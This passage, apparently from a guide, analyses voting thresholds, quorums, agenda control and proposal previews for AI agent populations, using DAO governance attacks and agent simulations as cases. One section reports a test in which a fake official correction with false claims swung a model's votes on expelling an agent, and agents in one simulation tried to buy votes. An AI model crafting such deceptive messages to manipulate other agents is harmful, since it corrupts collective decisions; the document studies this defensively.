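After deciding who votes, an operator must decide how many of them have to agree. A threshold such as "two-thirds" is incomplete unless the rule also specifies two-thirds of what. If six of the warehouse's twelve agents vote for an amendment, three vote against it, one abstains and two are offline, the amendment has the support of two-thirds of the agents that voted for or against it, but only half of all agents.

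| Denominator | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 6 of 9, or 67% |
| All ballots, including abstentions | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Everyone on the roll | 6 of 12, or 50% |

An amendment can meet a two-thirds requirement when only votes for and against count, yet lack a simple majority when every agent on the roll counts. If a designer writes "a two-thirds majority" and leaves the counting to a programmer, the programmer's choice determines whether such an amendment passes.

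An approval threshold can come with a quorum. A *participation quorum* counts everyone who votes, while an *approval quorum* counts only those who vote in favour. When the threshold is a share of the whole roll, as with the warehouse's seven votes out of twelve, it guarantees a minimum number of supporters, so a separate quorum adds nothing. Populations that count only the votes for and against need one. The public goods game that Niranjani and colleagues ran had no quorum, so one yea and five abstentions would have made a rule for all six agents.

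### When a vote against helps a proposal pass

Participation quorums have a defect in that an extra vote against a proposal can make it pass. Suppose a proposal needs more votes for than against, and at least 40 members must vote. If 35 vote for it and four vote against, it fails because only 39 have voted. If one more opponent had voted, the total would have reached 40 and the proposal would have passed by 35 to 5.

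With 35 supporters, the result depends on the number of opponents who vote:

| Votes against | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Fails, because too few members voted |
| 5 to 34 | Passes |
| 35 or more | Fails, because it has no majority |

Opponents should therefore stay away unless they can muster 35 votes. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes, so opponents often urge people to stay at home. A boycott takes some organising among people, and it exposes anyone who turns up as a likely supporter. An operator with twenty agents only has to tell them to watch the running count and vote at the last second, or not at all.

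An approval quorum removes opponents' incentive not to vote, because only votes in favour count towards it. Under the participation quorum of 40, a proposal needs at least 21 supporters to pass, against 19 opponents. An approval quorum of 21 guarantees the same minimum support, and the 35 supporters then win whether or not their opponents vote. However, 21 members could then pass a rule that nobody else has looked at, so an approval quorum of 21 is less suitable than a participation quorum of 40 if the aim is to show that many members have considered a proposal.

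### Debian and Tezos

Two software projects have used their own formulas for years. Debian, whose volunteers produce a free operating system, sets an approval quorum that grows with the square root of its membership. With *N* developers on the roll, an option needs at least

1.5 × √*N*

of them to rank it above the default, which is to make no decision. To change the constitution, the developers who prefer the change to the default must also outnumber those who prefer the default by three to one.

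| Members | Quorum | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |

Debian has roughly a thousand developers, so 48 of them could amend its constitution if nobody objected. Because amendments need a 3:1 majority, 17 opponents would be enough to stop those 48 (17 × 3 = 51). These rules let a small group pass an amendment and an even smaller one block it, which suits volunteers who mostly ignore votes they don't care about.

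A quorum of 1.5 times the square root of the population works only if objectors are paying attention. In a population of 10,000 agents, 150 could rewrite the constitution while the rest were busy with their tasks. This quorum also doesn't protect against copied voters, since adding 900 copies to a roll of 100 raises it only from 15 to 48.

Tezos is a blockchain whose stakeholders vote on upgrades to its software, with votes weighted by stake. An upgrade needs 80% of the votes for and against. Its participation quorum follows past turnout, and since 2019 the rule has been

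*average* = 0.8 × *old average* + 0.2 × *latest turnout*

*quorum* = 20% + 0.5 × *average*

so that the quorum always lies between 20% and 70%. A stakeholder can also vote "pass", which counts towards the quorum but not towards the 80%.

The quorum adjusts to turnout so that it doesn't become impossible to meet when interest declines, but this works only down to a point. If turnout settles at 50%, the quorum settles at 45% and votes are valid. If turnout settles at 30%, the quorum falls only towards 35%, which is still too high. Turnout and quorum are equal at 40%, so a community whose turnout stays below that can never pass anything.

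Agents would start at the high end of the formula's range. If every agent votes every time, the quorum is at its ceiling of 70%. If a failed server then takes 40% of the agents offline, turnout drops to 60%. The quorum falls after each vote, to 66%, 63%, 60.2% and then 58%, so four votes in a row are void and the fifth can succeed. That delay is tolerable if votes happen every ten minutes, but Tezos takes weeks over each vote, so the same adjustment would take months there.

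Tezos also has the defect of every participation quorum, which is that opponents can sometimes block an upgrade by not voting. With a quorum of 45%, an upgrade supported by 40% of the stake and opposed by 6% passes if the opponents vote and fails if they don't.

### Compound's Proposal 289

The lending service Compound uses an approval quorum. Its Proposal 289 shows how little protection a quorum gives when most members are absent. The proposal, made in July 2024, was to put 499,000 of Compound's own tokens, then worth about $24 million, into a product run by a group of investors who called themselves the Golden Boys. Twenty-nine accounts won the vote with bought and borrowed tokens.

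The Compound proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound had issued 10 million tokens, so about 13% of them were used to vote, and less than 7% were used to vote in favour. The quorum was 400,000 votes in favour, which the proposal easily exceeded.

Raising the quorum enough to stop the attackers' proposal would also have prevented Compound's other members from passing anything. The quorum would have had to exceed 682,191 votes, and those members managed only 633,636, even in an emergency with the forum in uproar.

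A higher approval threshold would have worked better. The proposal received 51.8% of the votes cast. Under a two-thirds rule, the accounts backing it would have needed twice as many votes as their opponents, or about 1.27 million. Unlike a quorum, this requirement rises with the number of opposing votes. However, the same accounts could then have vetoed whatever the others wanted, because the others would have needed 1.36 million votes to overrule them. Compound's members might have accepted that, since a blocked proposal leaves the money where it is. The two sides eventually negotiated, and the investors gave up the transfer.

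### Why 64%

A second reason to require a supermajority is that amendments passed by simple majority can go round in circles. Suppose the warehouse's three firms, with four votes each, are dividing up the early-morning bays. Firms A and B share them and leave C with none. C then offers B a better share, and B and C outvote A. A, now left with none, makes an offer to C. For any division of the bays, some other division is better for two of the firms, so the amendments need never stop. Agents that can vote every few seconds may keep going long after human legislators would have tired of it.

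In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff look for a threshold that stops the cycling without requiring unanimity. They treat each proposal as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing that can vary, such as the size of a fine and the length of a ban. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. The favourites may be spread evenly, or be dense in the middle and thin out gradually, but they can't form separate clusters. Under these assumptions, there is at least one proposal that no other can beat with 64% of the vote.

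The number comes from geometry. A voter prefers a rival to the current rule if the voter's favourite lies on the rival's side of a line halfway between them. If the current rule is at the average of all the favourites, the question is how many favourites can lie on one side of a line that misses the average. When they are spread evenly over a region with *n* dimensions and no dents or holes, the answer is at most

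1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n*

The required majority is 50% in one dimension, 56% in two and 58% in three. It stays below 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%, however many dimensions there are (*e* is about 2.718), so a 64% majority is always enough.

The unbeatable proposal that the theorem guarantees could still be a bad one, and a population that starts elsewhere may get stuck before reaching it. The assumption about clusters also matters a great deal for agents, because copies of a few models would probably form clusters, as the three firms do. Any two of the firms make up 67% of the vote, which is more than 64%. With three equal blocs, the threshold must exceed two-thirds to stop the cycling, so every bloc must supply some of the votes. The warehouse's requirement of ten out of twelve for entrenched rules is high enough.

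### A majority that doesn't break up

In a group of three, a lasting majority of two is worse for the third member than cycling, which gives everyone a turn. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated workers who choose how many hours to work while a planner sets their income tax. In one version, the workers read each candidate's reasoning and proposed tax rates, then elect a planner by majority every tax year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other. Their utility, a score that combines income with the burden of work, stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's tax plan.

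Karten and colleagues call the small society a textbook case of majority tyranny. It may be, but workers in the simulation differ in skill, and a less skilled worker would earn less under any planner. To show exploitation, the experiment would have to compare the third worker's score with what the same worker gets when everyone takes turns in office. The comparison with the 100-worker run is also weak, because that run used different tax brackets. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

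However good the evidence is, a simple majority, a 64% rule and a two-thirds rule all require two votes in a group of three. Only a threshold above two-thirds protects the third member, because it gives that member a veto. Vetoing a change to an ordinary rule leaves the old rule in force. But an election has to put somebody in office, so the constitution would also have to specify who sets the taxes when nobody gets three votes.

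### Thresholds that survive their own vote

If members can also vote on the threshold, some thresholds will not last. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), call a voting rule *self-stable* if members voting under it would not replace it with another. In their model, members don't know which proposals will come up, but they know roughly how often they will want change. Those who expect to want frequent change prefer a low threshold.

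Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose three agents are deciding how many of them must agree to a change. Two want one agent to be enough, and the third wants to require two. Each agent prefers thresholds closer to its favourite.

- If one vote is enough, the third agent uses its vote to raise the threshold to two.
- If it takes two votes, the other two lower the threshold to one.
- If it takes three, all of them agree to lower it.

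The remedy is to require a separate number of votes to change the threshold. If changing it takes two votes, a threshold of one is safe because only one agent objects to it. Barberà and Jackson proved that a stable pair of numbers always exists, and they consider it dangerous to use one rule for both purposes. The warehouse requires seven votes for ordinary rules and ten to change that threshold. Whether this pair is stable depends on what the agents want.

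Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, reach the opposite view of the single rule. Their problem is how a group can start from nothing, since a vote on how to vote needs a voting rule already. They have the members agree on some principles first and then work out which rule follows:

1. Every proposal is either accepted or rejected, as the votes determine.
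2. An extra vote in favour never turns acceptance into rejection.
3. It doesn't matter whose votes they are.
4. The group can't accept two proposals if nobody could approve both.
5. Among the rules that remain, start with the one that needs the fewest votes.

A participation quorum breaks Principle 2 if opponents switch between voting and staying away, although here members only approve or don't. Principles 1 to 3 leave only rules that depend on how many members approve. Principle 4 rules out any threshold of half or less, because two halves of the group could otherwise pass contradictory rules. This also prevents the cycle among the three agents, which needed a threshold of one in three. Of the remaining thresholds, Principle 5 selects a simple majority.

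Under one proposed rule, an amendment that changes the threshold must pass under both the old threshold and the new one, so the higher of the two applies. A group can raise its threshold from a half to three-quarters only if more than three-quarters support the change, and it needs the same support to lower it again.

If a vote to raise the threshold for amendments doesn't have to meet the new threshold itself, six agents out of ten could pass the rules they like and then vote, six to four, that all future changes need unanimity. The other four would be bound by a requirement that the six could not have met. Requiring the vote to meet the new threshold would mean that the six need the other four votes as well.

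Abramowitz and colleagues assume that each member has a favourite threshold and, on either side of it, prefers closer thresholds to more distant ones. Suppose that of ten agents, two want changes to need six votes, two want seven, three want eight, two want nine and one wants ten. The threshold starts at six. Eight agents want seven or more, so it can rise to seven. It stops there because raising it to eight would take eight votes, and only six agents want eight or more. It can't fall back to six either, since that would take seven votes and only two agents want it. The group reaches the same threshold whether it moves one step at a time or goes directly to the highest one that enough members support.

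The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required all 13 states to agree to any amendment. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) notes that its replacement needed only nine states to ratify it. Under the double test, all 13 would have had to approve the move from 13 to nine, but the new constitution took effect when the ninth state ratified it. A group that can't meet its old threshold may ignore it, as the states did, and agents that can edit their own rules file could do the same.

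These results all take the voters' preferences as given and stable. Nobody has measured which thresholds language models prefer, or whether a model would give the same answer if asked twice. Abramowitz and colleagues also assume a fixed membership, though they note that real communities have to add and remove members. Membership changed in the simulation that provides the most detailed record of agents voting under a supermajority rule, because some of the agents died.

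### Five towns with a 70% rule

*Emergence World* ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth had three agents each on Gemini and Grok and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini. All five towns had the same map, ten jobs and starting constitution of five articles. Agents lost energy constantly, spent credits to recharge it, and died if it reached zero.

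Agents had to go to the town hall to propose or vote. A language model acting as administrator checked proposals for clarity and duplication. When a proposal reached 70% support, the administrator carried it out, which could mean amending the constitution, registering a new tool, or creating or removing an agent. Proposers also had a private incentive, because getting a proposal accepted was one way to restore the "influence" level each agent had to maintain.

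The table combines figures from Akkil and colleagues with the proposal counts and voting shares in Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Proposals | Votes in favour | New articles | Alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 58 | 98% | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini | 26 | 73% | 12 | 10 |
| Mixed | 59 | 63% | 15 | 3 |
| Grok | 10 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | no votes cast | 0 | 0 |

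The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public claims must be testable. By the end, their constitution had grown from five articles to 37. That count measures only how much the agents wrote, since Akkil and colleagues didn't check whether anyone obeyed the articles.

Agents also tried to trade votes. In the Grok town they made about 25 offers to buy a vote, but across all five towns only two vote trades show up in the voting and payment records. One was a swap of votes, and in the other the recipient publicly rejected and returned the payment. The Grok agents all died within four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven, so those two towns had less time to legislate.

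The comparison between models is weak. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but the numbers varied, and they report only one representative run of each. They also used cheaper models instead of the companies' best ones, because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and newer models have since replaced all four. The results are more useful as an example of a 70% rule in practice than as a ranking of models.

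### Seventy per cent of whom?

*Emergence World* gives two denominators for its 70% threshold. In its account of the platform, a proposal goes to a vote among the "eligible present population" and passes at 70%. Article 1 of the towns' constitution requires at least 70% of all agents to vote in favour, with the proposer's vote counted automatically. If five of ten living agents are at the town hall, a proposal could need four votes under the first description but would need seven under Article 1.

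In the Claude town, proposals passed with six votes besides the proposer's, which fits Article 1. All ten agents there stayed alive, so we can't tell from that town whether dead agents still counted toward the total used to calculate the threshold. Seven agents died in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues don't say whether they stayed on the roll. The table gives the votes needed with and without the dead agents counted.

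| Living agents | If the dead still count | If the dead leave the roll |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 (all of them) | 5 |
| 6 | impossible | 5 |
| 5 | impossible | 4 |
| 4 | impossible | 3 |
| 3 | impossible | 3 (all of them) |

Suppose a population of ten agents needs seven votes to amend its constitution. If dead agents still count toward the total, the constitution can never be amended after the fourth death. The survivors can't even remove the dead agents from the roll, because that also takes seven votes. A quorum like Tezos's wouldn't help, because its formula never reaches a turnout of three in ten.

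If dead agents no longer count toward the total, a 70% threshold requires 2.1 votes from three survivors, which rounds up to all three. One dissenting vote is then enough to block a proposal, although the same threshold allowed three dissenting votes in the original town. If "present" means present at the town hall, a survivor who goes there alone is 100% of the voters and can pass any proposal, because the proposer automatically votes for it.

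The survivors of the mixed town could probably still pass proposals, since the administrator marked their welcome protocol for a new agent as implemented. They had tried to recruit this agent and wrote that its arrival would take them from three members to four, but it never appeared.

The towns could also remove members by vote, and in one case an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. A rule that lets the majority remove members should specify what happens to the thresholds afterwards. One safe arrangement is to take members off the roll when they die or leave, but suspend constitutional amendments if fewer than some minimum remain, perhaps six of the original ten. The operator would then have to add members or approve changes directly.

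### What the 98% measures

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this a rubber stamp. They consider 55–85% a healthy range, because a lower rate suggests gridlock and a higher one suggests that nobody is objecting. That range is hard to reconcile with their own threshold, since a proposal fails if only six of the ten agents (60%) vote for it.

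Press accounts misread the 98% figure, which is the share of votes cast in favour. Gizmodo reported that the town passed 98% of its proposals. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, wrote that all 332 votes were in favour, but about 325 were for and seven against. Passing 98% of the proposals would have meant passing 57. At six recorded votes each, that would take 342 votes in favour, more than the agents cast in total.

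The same arithmetic limits how many proposals could have passed. Allowing for rounding in the 98%, there were at most 327 votes in favour, enough to pass 54 proposals, so at least four didn't pass. Voting a proposal down took four votes against, and agents cast at most eight of those, enough to defeat two. At least two proposals in this legislature, the busiest of the five, must therefore have failed without being voted down, whether because too few agents voted or because the administrator or the proposer dropped them.

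The 98% may also be too high, because a proposal passed automatically at its seventh favourable vote, including the proposer's, so up to three agents might never have voted on it. Nine agents besides the proposer could have voted on each of 58 proposals, but they cast only 332 of the 522 possible votes. True support would have been 62% if the 190 missing votes had all been against, and almost 99% if they had all been in favour.

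The effect of early closing depends on the order in which agents vote. Suppose two of the ten agents oppose a proposal, leaving seven supporters besides the proposer. If these nine arrive at the town hall in random order, an average of 1.5 opponents will vote before the sixth supporter, and recorded support will be 80%. True support among the nine is 78%, so early closing raises the figure only slightly. But if supporters hurry to vote and opponents take longer to decide, three agents could oppose every proposal and recorded support would still be 100%.

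So early closing could have inflated the figure, but not by much unless opponents consistently voted late. Most of the agreement was probably real. Akkil and colleagues have released the voting logs, which could be used to check whether agents voted against a rule more often when they went fifth or sixth than when they went first. A better design would keep the ballot open until all ten had answered. Collecting the extra three answers would take almost no effort, and the operator would learn whether a rule passed by ten to nil or by seven to three.

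### Making every agent vote

Low turnout is easy to fix with agents. A program can show each one the proposal and wait for its answer before continuing, whereas a country that wants everyone to vote has to threaten fines. If every agent has to answer, nobody can take over a population like Compound's while other members stay away, or defeat a proposal by boycotting the vote.

Article 2 of the towns' constitution made voting a duty and called silence a violation, but no program enforced it. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes on their two proposals. The Claude agents voted and approved almost everything, although their prompt told them to weigh the pros and cons and "not simply vote 'for' everything".

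An answer doesn't show that the agent has thought about the proposal, and compulsion can make inattention more dangerous. Suppose ten agents vote by simple majority of the whole roll, so six votes are needed. Four of them study a harmful amendment and vote against it. The other six are busy with their own tasks. If voting is voluntary and those six stay away, the amendment gets no votes. If they have to vote, it passes when all six say yes:

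| Chance that an inattentive agent says yes | Chance that the amendment passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 98% | 89% |

These figures assume that the six decide independently, which copies of one model are unlikely to do.

When a threshold is a share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against, which protects the existing rules from proposals that few agents have considered. Compulsory voting removes this protection because agents that have not considered a proposal must still vote, and they tend to give their model's default answer. Such proposals can then pass if the default is yes, and useful repairs can fail if it is no.

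Niranjani and colleagues required a brief justification with every vote, but this is only a partial remedy, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a proposal it has barely considered. Occasionally slipping in a plainly harmful proposal, and cancelling it after the count, is more informative. If six agents out of ten approve a rule that gives all their credits to the proposer, those six agents' other votes deserve little weight.

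A compulsory ballot should also let agents abstain, with the threshold still set as a share of the whole roll. An agent with no view can then say so, and abstaining has the same effect as not voting. The amendment above would then get no votes in favour, provided the six busy agents admit they haven't read it and abstain.

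## How proposals are drafted, checked and shown to voters

Before agents vote, someone decides which proposals reach the ballot, what wording or code they contain, and which of their effects voters see. These decisions can change the result even if the eligible voters, threshold and quorum stay the same.

### The right to propose

Political scientists call control over what comes to a vote *agenda power*. Suppose five agents are deciding how long to ban an agent that overstays in a loading bay. There is currently no ban. Their favourite lengths are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours, and each prefers lengths closer to its favourite. If anyone can propose, six hours beats any alternative put against it, because at least three of the five agents prefer it.

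Now suppose only the agent that favours ten hours can make proposals, and the others can only vote yes or no. It proposes ten. The agent that favours eight votes yes. The agent that favours six also votes yes, because ten hours is closer to six than no ban is. The ten-hour ban passes, although three of the five agents would rather have six hours.

A proposer can gain more when the existing rule is worse. If the ban were already five hours, the agent that favours six would reject anything above seven. Agenda power is therefore greatest in a crisis, when almost any change is better than none.

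Most agent experiments give many agents the right to propose. In the fishery, each agent can propose one law per round, and Rehm notes that the study did not vary control of the agenda. In Akkil and colleagues' *Emergence World*, any agent can even propose a software tool it has written, which the whole population can use once the vote passes.

DAOs usually require a proposer to hold a minimum number of tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues report that some send proposals to a committee first, and that many hold a forum discussion or trial vote, though often only by custom. The token requirement is a weak filter, because for 17 of the 26 organisations they examined, the exchange Uniswap alone had more than enough tokens available to meet it.

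Wide proposal rights let an attacker hide a harmful proposal among harmless ones. In 2023 an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, a trading service, over two months. Nobody else voted on them, so the attacker hid a transfer of the organisation's funds in another proposal. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, put the loss at $230,000 and blame a lack of documentation for members. But the organisation had been inactive for ten months, so better documentation would probably not have prevented the loss. Limiting the number of open proposals per account helps a little, and limiting it per principal helps more.

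### From an idea to a binding rule

Once agents agree on an idea, it has to be turned into a rule. In *Project Sid*, a language model did this after the vote. Other simulations use a program that matches agents' proposals to a fixed list of actions it can enforce. Rehm argues that such a program loses or garbles any proposal its designer did not expect, and that the designer in effect decides which institutions are possible.

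In Rehm's software, GovSim-SelfGovern, the agents write the code themselves, so their proposals don't have to be translated into it. The experimenter still decides what a law can change, and the agents could not, for example, make the ballot secret.

An agent can write a law as code and still describe it incorrectly. One agent drafted an emergency law with an opening comment that promised a "fair lottery" to decide who would leave when fish ran low. The code had no lottery and instead sorted the agents by how long they had been in the fishery. All five had been there from the start, so the first agent on the program's list stayed. The dry run showed that the other four, including the author, would be removed. The law passed 3–2, all three yes votes came from agents it would remove, and nobody in that community starved.

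The voters in these runs saw only a one-sentence summary and the dry-run report, not the code or its comments. The same language model drafted the laws, summarised them and voted on them. If it misread its own code while drafting, it could easily make the same mistake in the summary.

### Three levels of scarcity

The five agents in the fishery each needed seven fish per round, or 35 in total. Whatever they left in the lake doubled before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake could therefore supply half its capacity every round indefinitely. Rehm ran three versions, some in which the agents could make laws and some in which they could not. A community counted as surviving if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if it expelled members.

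| Version | Lake capacity | Sustainable catch | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 40 (75.0%) |
| Tight | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 2 of 40 (5.0%) |
| Fatal | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the tight version, the early surplus was just enough to cover the later shortfall if the agents saved it. In the fatal version, the lake could eventually feed only four of them.

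The evidence for the apparently large gain under abundance is weak. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. In 12 pairs only the community with laws survived, and in three only the one without, which gives *p* = 0.035. But this was one of six comparisons, and even if none of the six differences were real, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one looking significant. The Holm method, a standard correction for this, raises *p* to 0.211. Results also varied across the eight models. Five did better with laws, but Mistral Small 4 survived in only one of five runs with laws, compared with three of five without.

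### Expulsions that failed at the vote

The agents were willing to draft harsh laws. Rehm sorted the 2,171 valid proposals from the main experiment by type.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the dry run | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that the dry run did not trigger | 4.5% | 7.1% |

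Rehm concludes that the vote was the main obstacle, because the agents wrote the laws that would have saved the group and then rejected them. This is only partly convincing, because in the fatal version, 91 of the 118 expulsion laws that named whom to expel would have removed at least two agents, although the lake could feed four. Removing one might not have been enough after overfishing had reduced the stock, but many of these laws probably went too far. Even the agents that would have stayed voted for the multiple expulsions only 18% of the time.

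Three further experiments changed the fatal version, with 40 runs of each:

| Change | Survived | How |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (2.5%) | Expelled four of five |
| Extended reasoning | 11 (27.5%) | All 11 expelled members |
| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 6 (15.0%) | Every expulsion law took effect |
| Treasury starts with 100 fish | 11 (27.5%) | Ten kept all five members |

Models that used extended reasoning, working through a problem at length before answering, passed 62% of the laws they proposed, compared with 24% without it. Communities with extended reasoning survived at the same rate as those with the treasury, but those that reached the twelfth round had about two agents left on average, compared with more than four with the treasury.

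The runs with a dictator are a poor test of whether voting caused the collapses, because the dictators enacted only 3.3 laws per run, compared with 3.7 passed by majorities and 10.6 with extended reasoning. A dictator that reasoned at length would be a fairer comparison. The treasury result matters more to an operator because it shows that a shortage can look like a failure of governance. The agents still had to pass a law to spend the reserve, and some did once they had something to share.

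### Replaying one law

Expulsion laws passed more often when the dry run named nobody, but those laws may have differed in other ways. Rehm therefore ran a controlled replay:

1. Rehm took a conservation law that one community had enacted. When the stock fell to a set level, it cut catches and removed any agent that could not live on its latest catch and savings.
2. Rehm changed the level. In one version the stock was already low enough, so the dry run removed an agent and the ballot named it. In the other, the law would act only if the stock fell to 10, so the dry run changed nothing and the ballot listed no effects.
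3. Each version got a harmless twin that gave the same agent a higher catch limit instead of removing it.
4. Eight models voted on every version, sometimes as the agent at risk and sometimes as a colleague. They saw either a one-sentence summary or the complete code.

| What the law did to the agent | Took effect at once | Only if the stock fell to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed it | 8.3% approved | 54.7% approved |
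| Helped it | 60.1% approved | 63.0% approved |

Removing an agent instead of helping it lowered approval by 52 percentage points when the law acted at once, but by only eight points when it might act later. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest difference between the two cases, approving immediate removal on none of 60 ballots and deferred removal on all 60.

Most voters had noticed the removal, so inattention alone doesn't explain their votes. Two-thirds of those voting on the deferred removal mentioned it in their reasons when they saw a summary, and 80% did when they saw the code. Showing the code instead of a summary lowered approval of the deferred removal from 74% to 35%, and of the immediate one from 12% to 4%. But it also lowered approval of the deferred removal's harmless twin from 81% to 45%. Seeing the code seems to have made voters warier in general, without making them better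 at telling harmful laws from harmless ones.

### Delay or a missing name

The deferred law took effect later than the immediate one, and its ballot did not name the agent to be removed. Rehm ran a follow-up to test these two differences separately. Some ballots gave only the number of agents an immediate law would remove ("1 agent"), while others named the agent a deferred law would remove. The table gives the share of voters who approved.

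| Removal | Voter at risk, named | Voter at risk, not named | Colleague at risk, named | Colleague at risk, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4% | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| If the stock falls to 10 | 15% | 54% | 51% | 56% |

Naming a colleague made little difference on average, whereas delay more than tripled approval. The name made a large difference when the voter was the one to be removed. When the ballot gave no name, voters approved their own future removal as readily as a colleague's. The ballot showed every agent's latest catch, so they could have worked out who was at risk, but many apparently did not.

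Rehm takes the replay as evidence that the form of a choice matters more than agents' ethical beliefs. But a removal that depends on a future disaster is also a different policy, because the disaster may never come. In the live games, 28 of the 31 enacted expulsion laws that named a victim were in runs that went on to remove somebody, compared with 24 of the 66 that named nobody. A voter can reasonably accept the risk that a colleague will be removed but reject a certain removal. The effect of the voter's own name is harder to defend, because the policy is the same and only the ballot information differs.

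### One sentence in the prompt

In the fatal setting, Rehm's short note appealing to duty to the community raised votes for self-removal from 34% to 91%, while one appealing to self-interest cut them to 2.5%. The duty note also praised expulsion laws and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded through the group's survival, so Rehm treats 91% as an upper limit on the effect of framing. The duty note raised approval for removing a colleague by only six points.

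According to another note, the group could remove an agent only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. With this note, approval for removing a colleague fell from 50% to 22.5%. A note that the removed agent would not survive long lowered it only to about 40%. The proposed law met none of the three conditions, so voters who took the first note as a rule had a simple reason to refuse. This may explain why procedure deterred voters more than a colleague's death did, which Rehm finds striking. It's more worrying that nearly a quarter approved anyway. If a constitution contains such a requirement, a program should check for the warning and the evidence before the ballot opens.

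False information can sway votes as much as framing can. In a small exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would change the votes of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The most effective message was a fake official correction with false claims about the shortage and the victim's consent. It raised approval from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. Because the search targeted that model, the result is weak evidence about others, but it is a good reason to prevent anyone with an interest in the outcome from adding text that looks official.

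### Previewing later effects

A dry run on the current state can miss most of what a law does. One community in Rehm's experiment voted on a population limit while fish were plentiful. The dry run changed nothing, but the law passed 3–2 and removed a member in the next round. Another community unanimously passed a law whose dry run set catch limits and listed all five agents as active. The law removed four of them two rounds later.

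The opposite mistake also occurred. Agents voted for a law to top up poor agents' accounts, which had passed its dry run because no agent was yet poor enough to qualify. The law didn't deduct the money from the treasury, so the checker would have cancelled every payment as wealth created from nothing.

A better preview would run the law in several situations, including one just past each condition in its code. With *k* separate yes-or-no conditions, there are up to 2^*k* combinations, or eight for three conditions and 1,024 for ten. That is manageable for laws as short as these. For the replayed law, the ballot might contain:

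| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Today | None |
| Stock falls to 10, catches unchanged | Removes Blair |
| Stock falls to 10, Blair catches seven | Removes nobody |

If a law picks agents for removal at random, a single dry run shows only one possible result, and the live program may remove a different agent. The preview should run such a law many times and report each agent's chance of removal. It should also include the laws already in force, since laws that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. The designer still has to choose which situations to preview and can miss an important one. Checking whether a law achieves its purpose requires a separate test on tasks set aside for it.

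Fuller previews may also stop some helpful laws. Both communities that enacted the hidden removals survived all twelve rounds without starvation, and a ballot naming the victims might have defeated those laws. But this is a weak argument for leaving the names out, because an agent that unknowingly votes for its own removal has not agreed to it, and the treasury saved as many communities without concealing anything.

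### The Tornado Cash proposal

An accurate preview doesn't protect voters if somebody changes the rule after the vote. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from, and holders of its TORN tokens vote on upgrades. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*, on 20 May 2023 they approved an upgrade that the proposer had presented as the same as an earlier, successful one. But it relied on a component that the proposer could replace. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that the proposer replaced it after the vote, so the code that ran was not what the token holders had approved.

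The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the organisation. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker took 483,000 tokens and sold most of them for about $890,000. The attacker then proposed returning control, and the members accepted by 517,000 votes to none.

A dry run before the vote would have shown only the harmless version. Comparing the code with the earlier upgrade could have helped, because the new proposal contained an extra feature that made the replacement possible, as Feichtinger and colleagues note. It is more reliable for voters to approve a digital fingerprint of the exact code and everything it depends on, because the program then will not run anything with a different fingerprint.

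If a written rule tells agents to follow the safety guidance in a shared folder, the ballot should include the guidance itself, and later edits to the guidance should count as amendments.

### Comparing the description with the code

Ma and colleagues examined 25,051 DAO proposals and found that about 90% lacked a complete description that matched their code. Much of this is carelessness. Nearly 16,500 proposals didn't describe what their code would do, and most of those came from one platform, Aragon.

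In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) scanned 10,190 proposals that had already taken effect on the Ethereum blockchain and confirmed 544 mismatches between description and code, of which they judged 69 malicious and 475 careless. One malicious proposal described a routine exchange of tokens, but its code transferred control of the system. Another, which voters approved, moved 90 units of Ethereum's currency and had only the letter "a" as its description.

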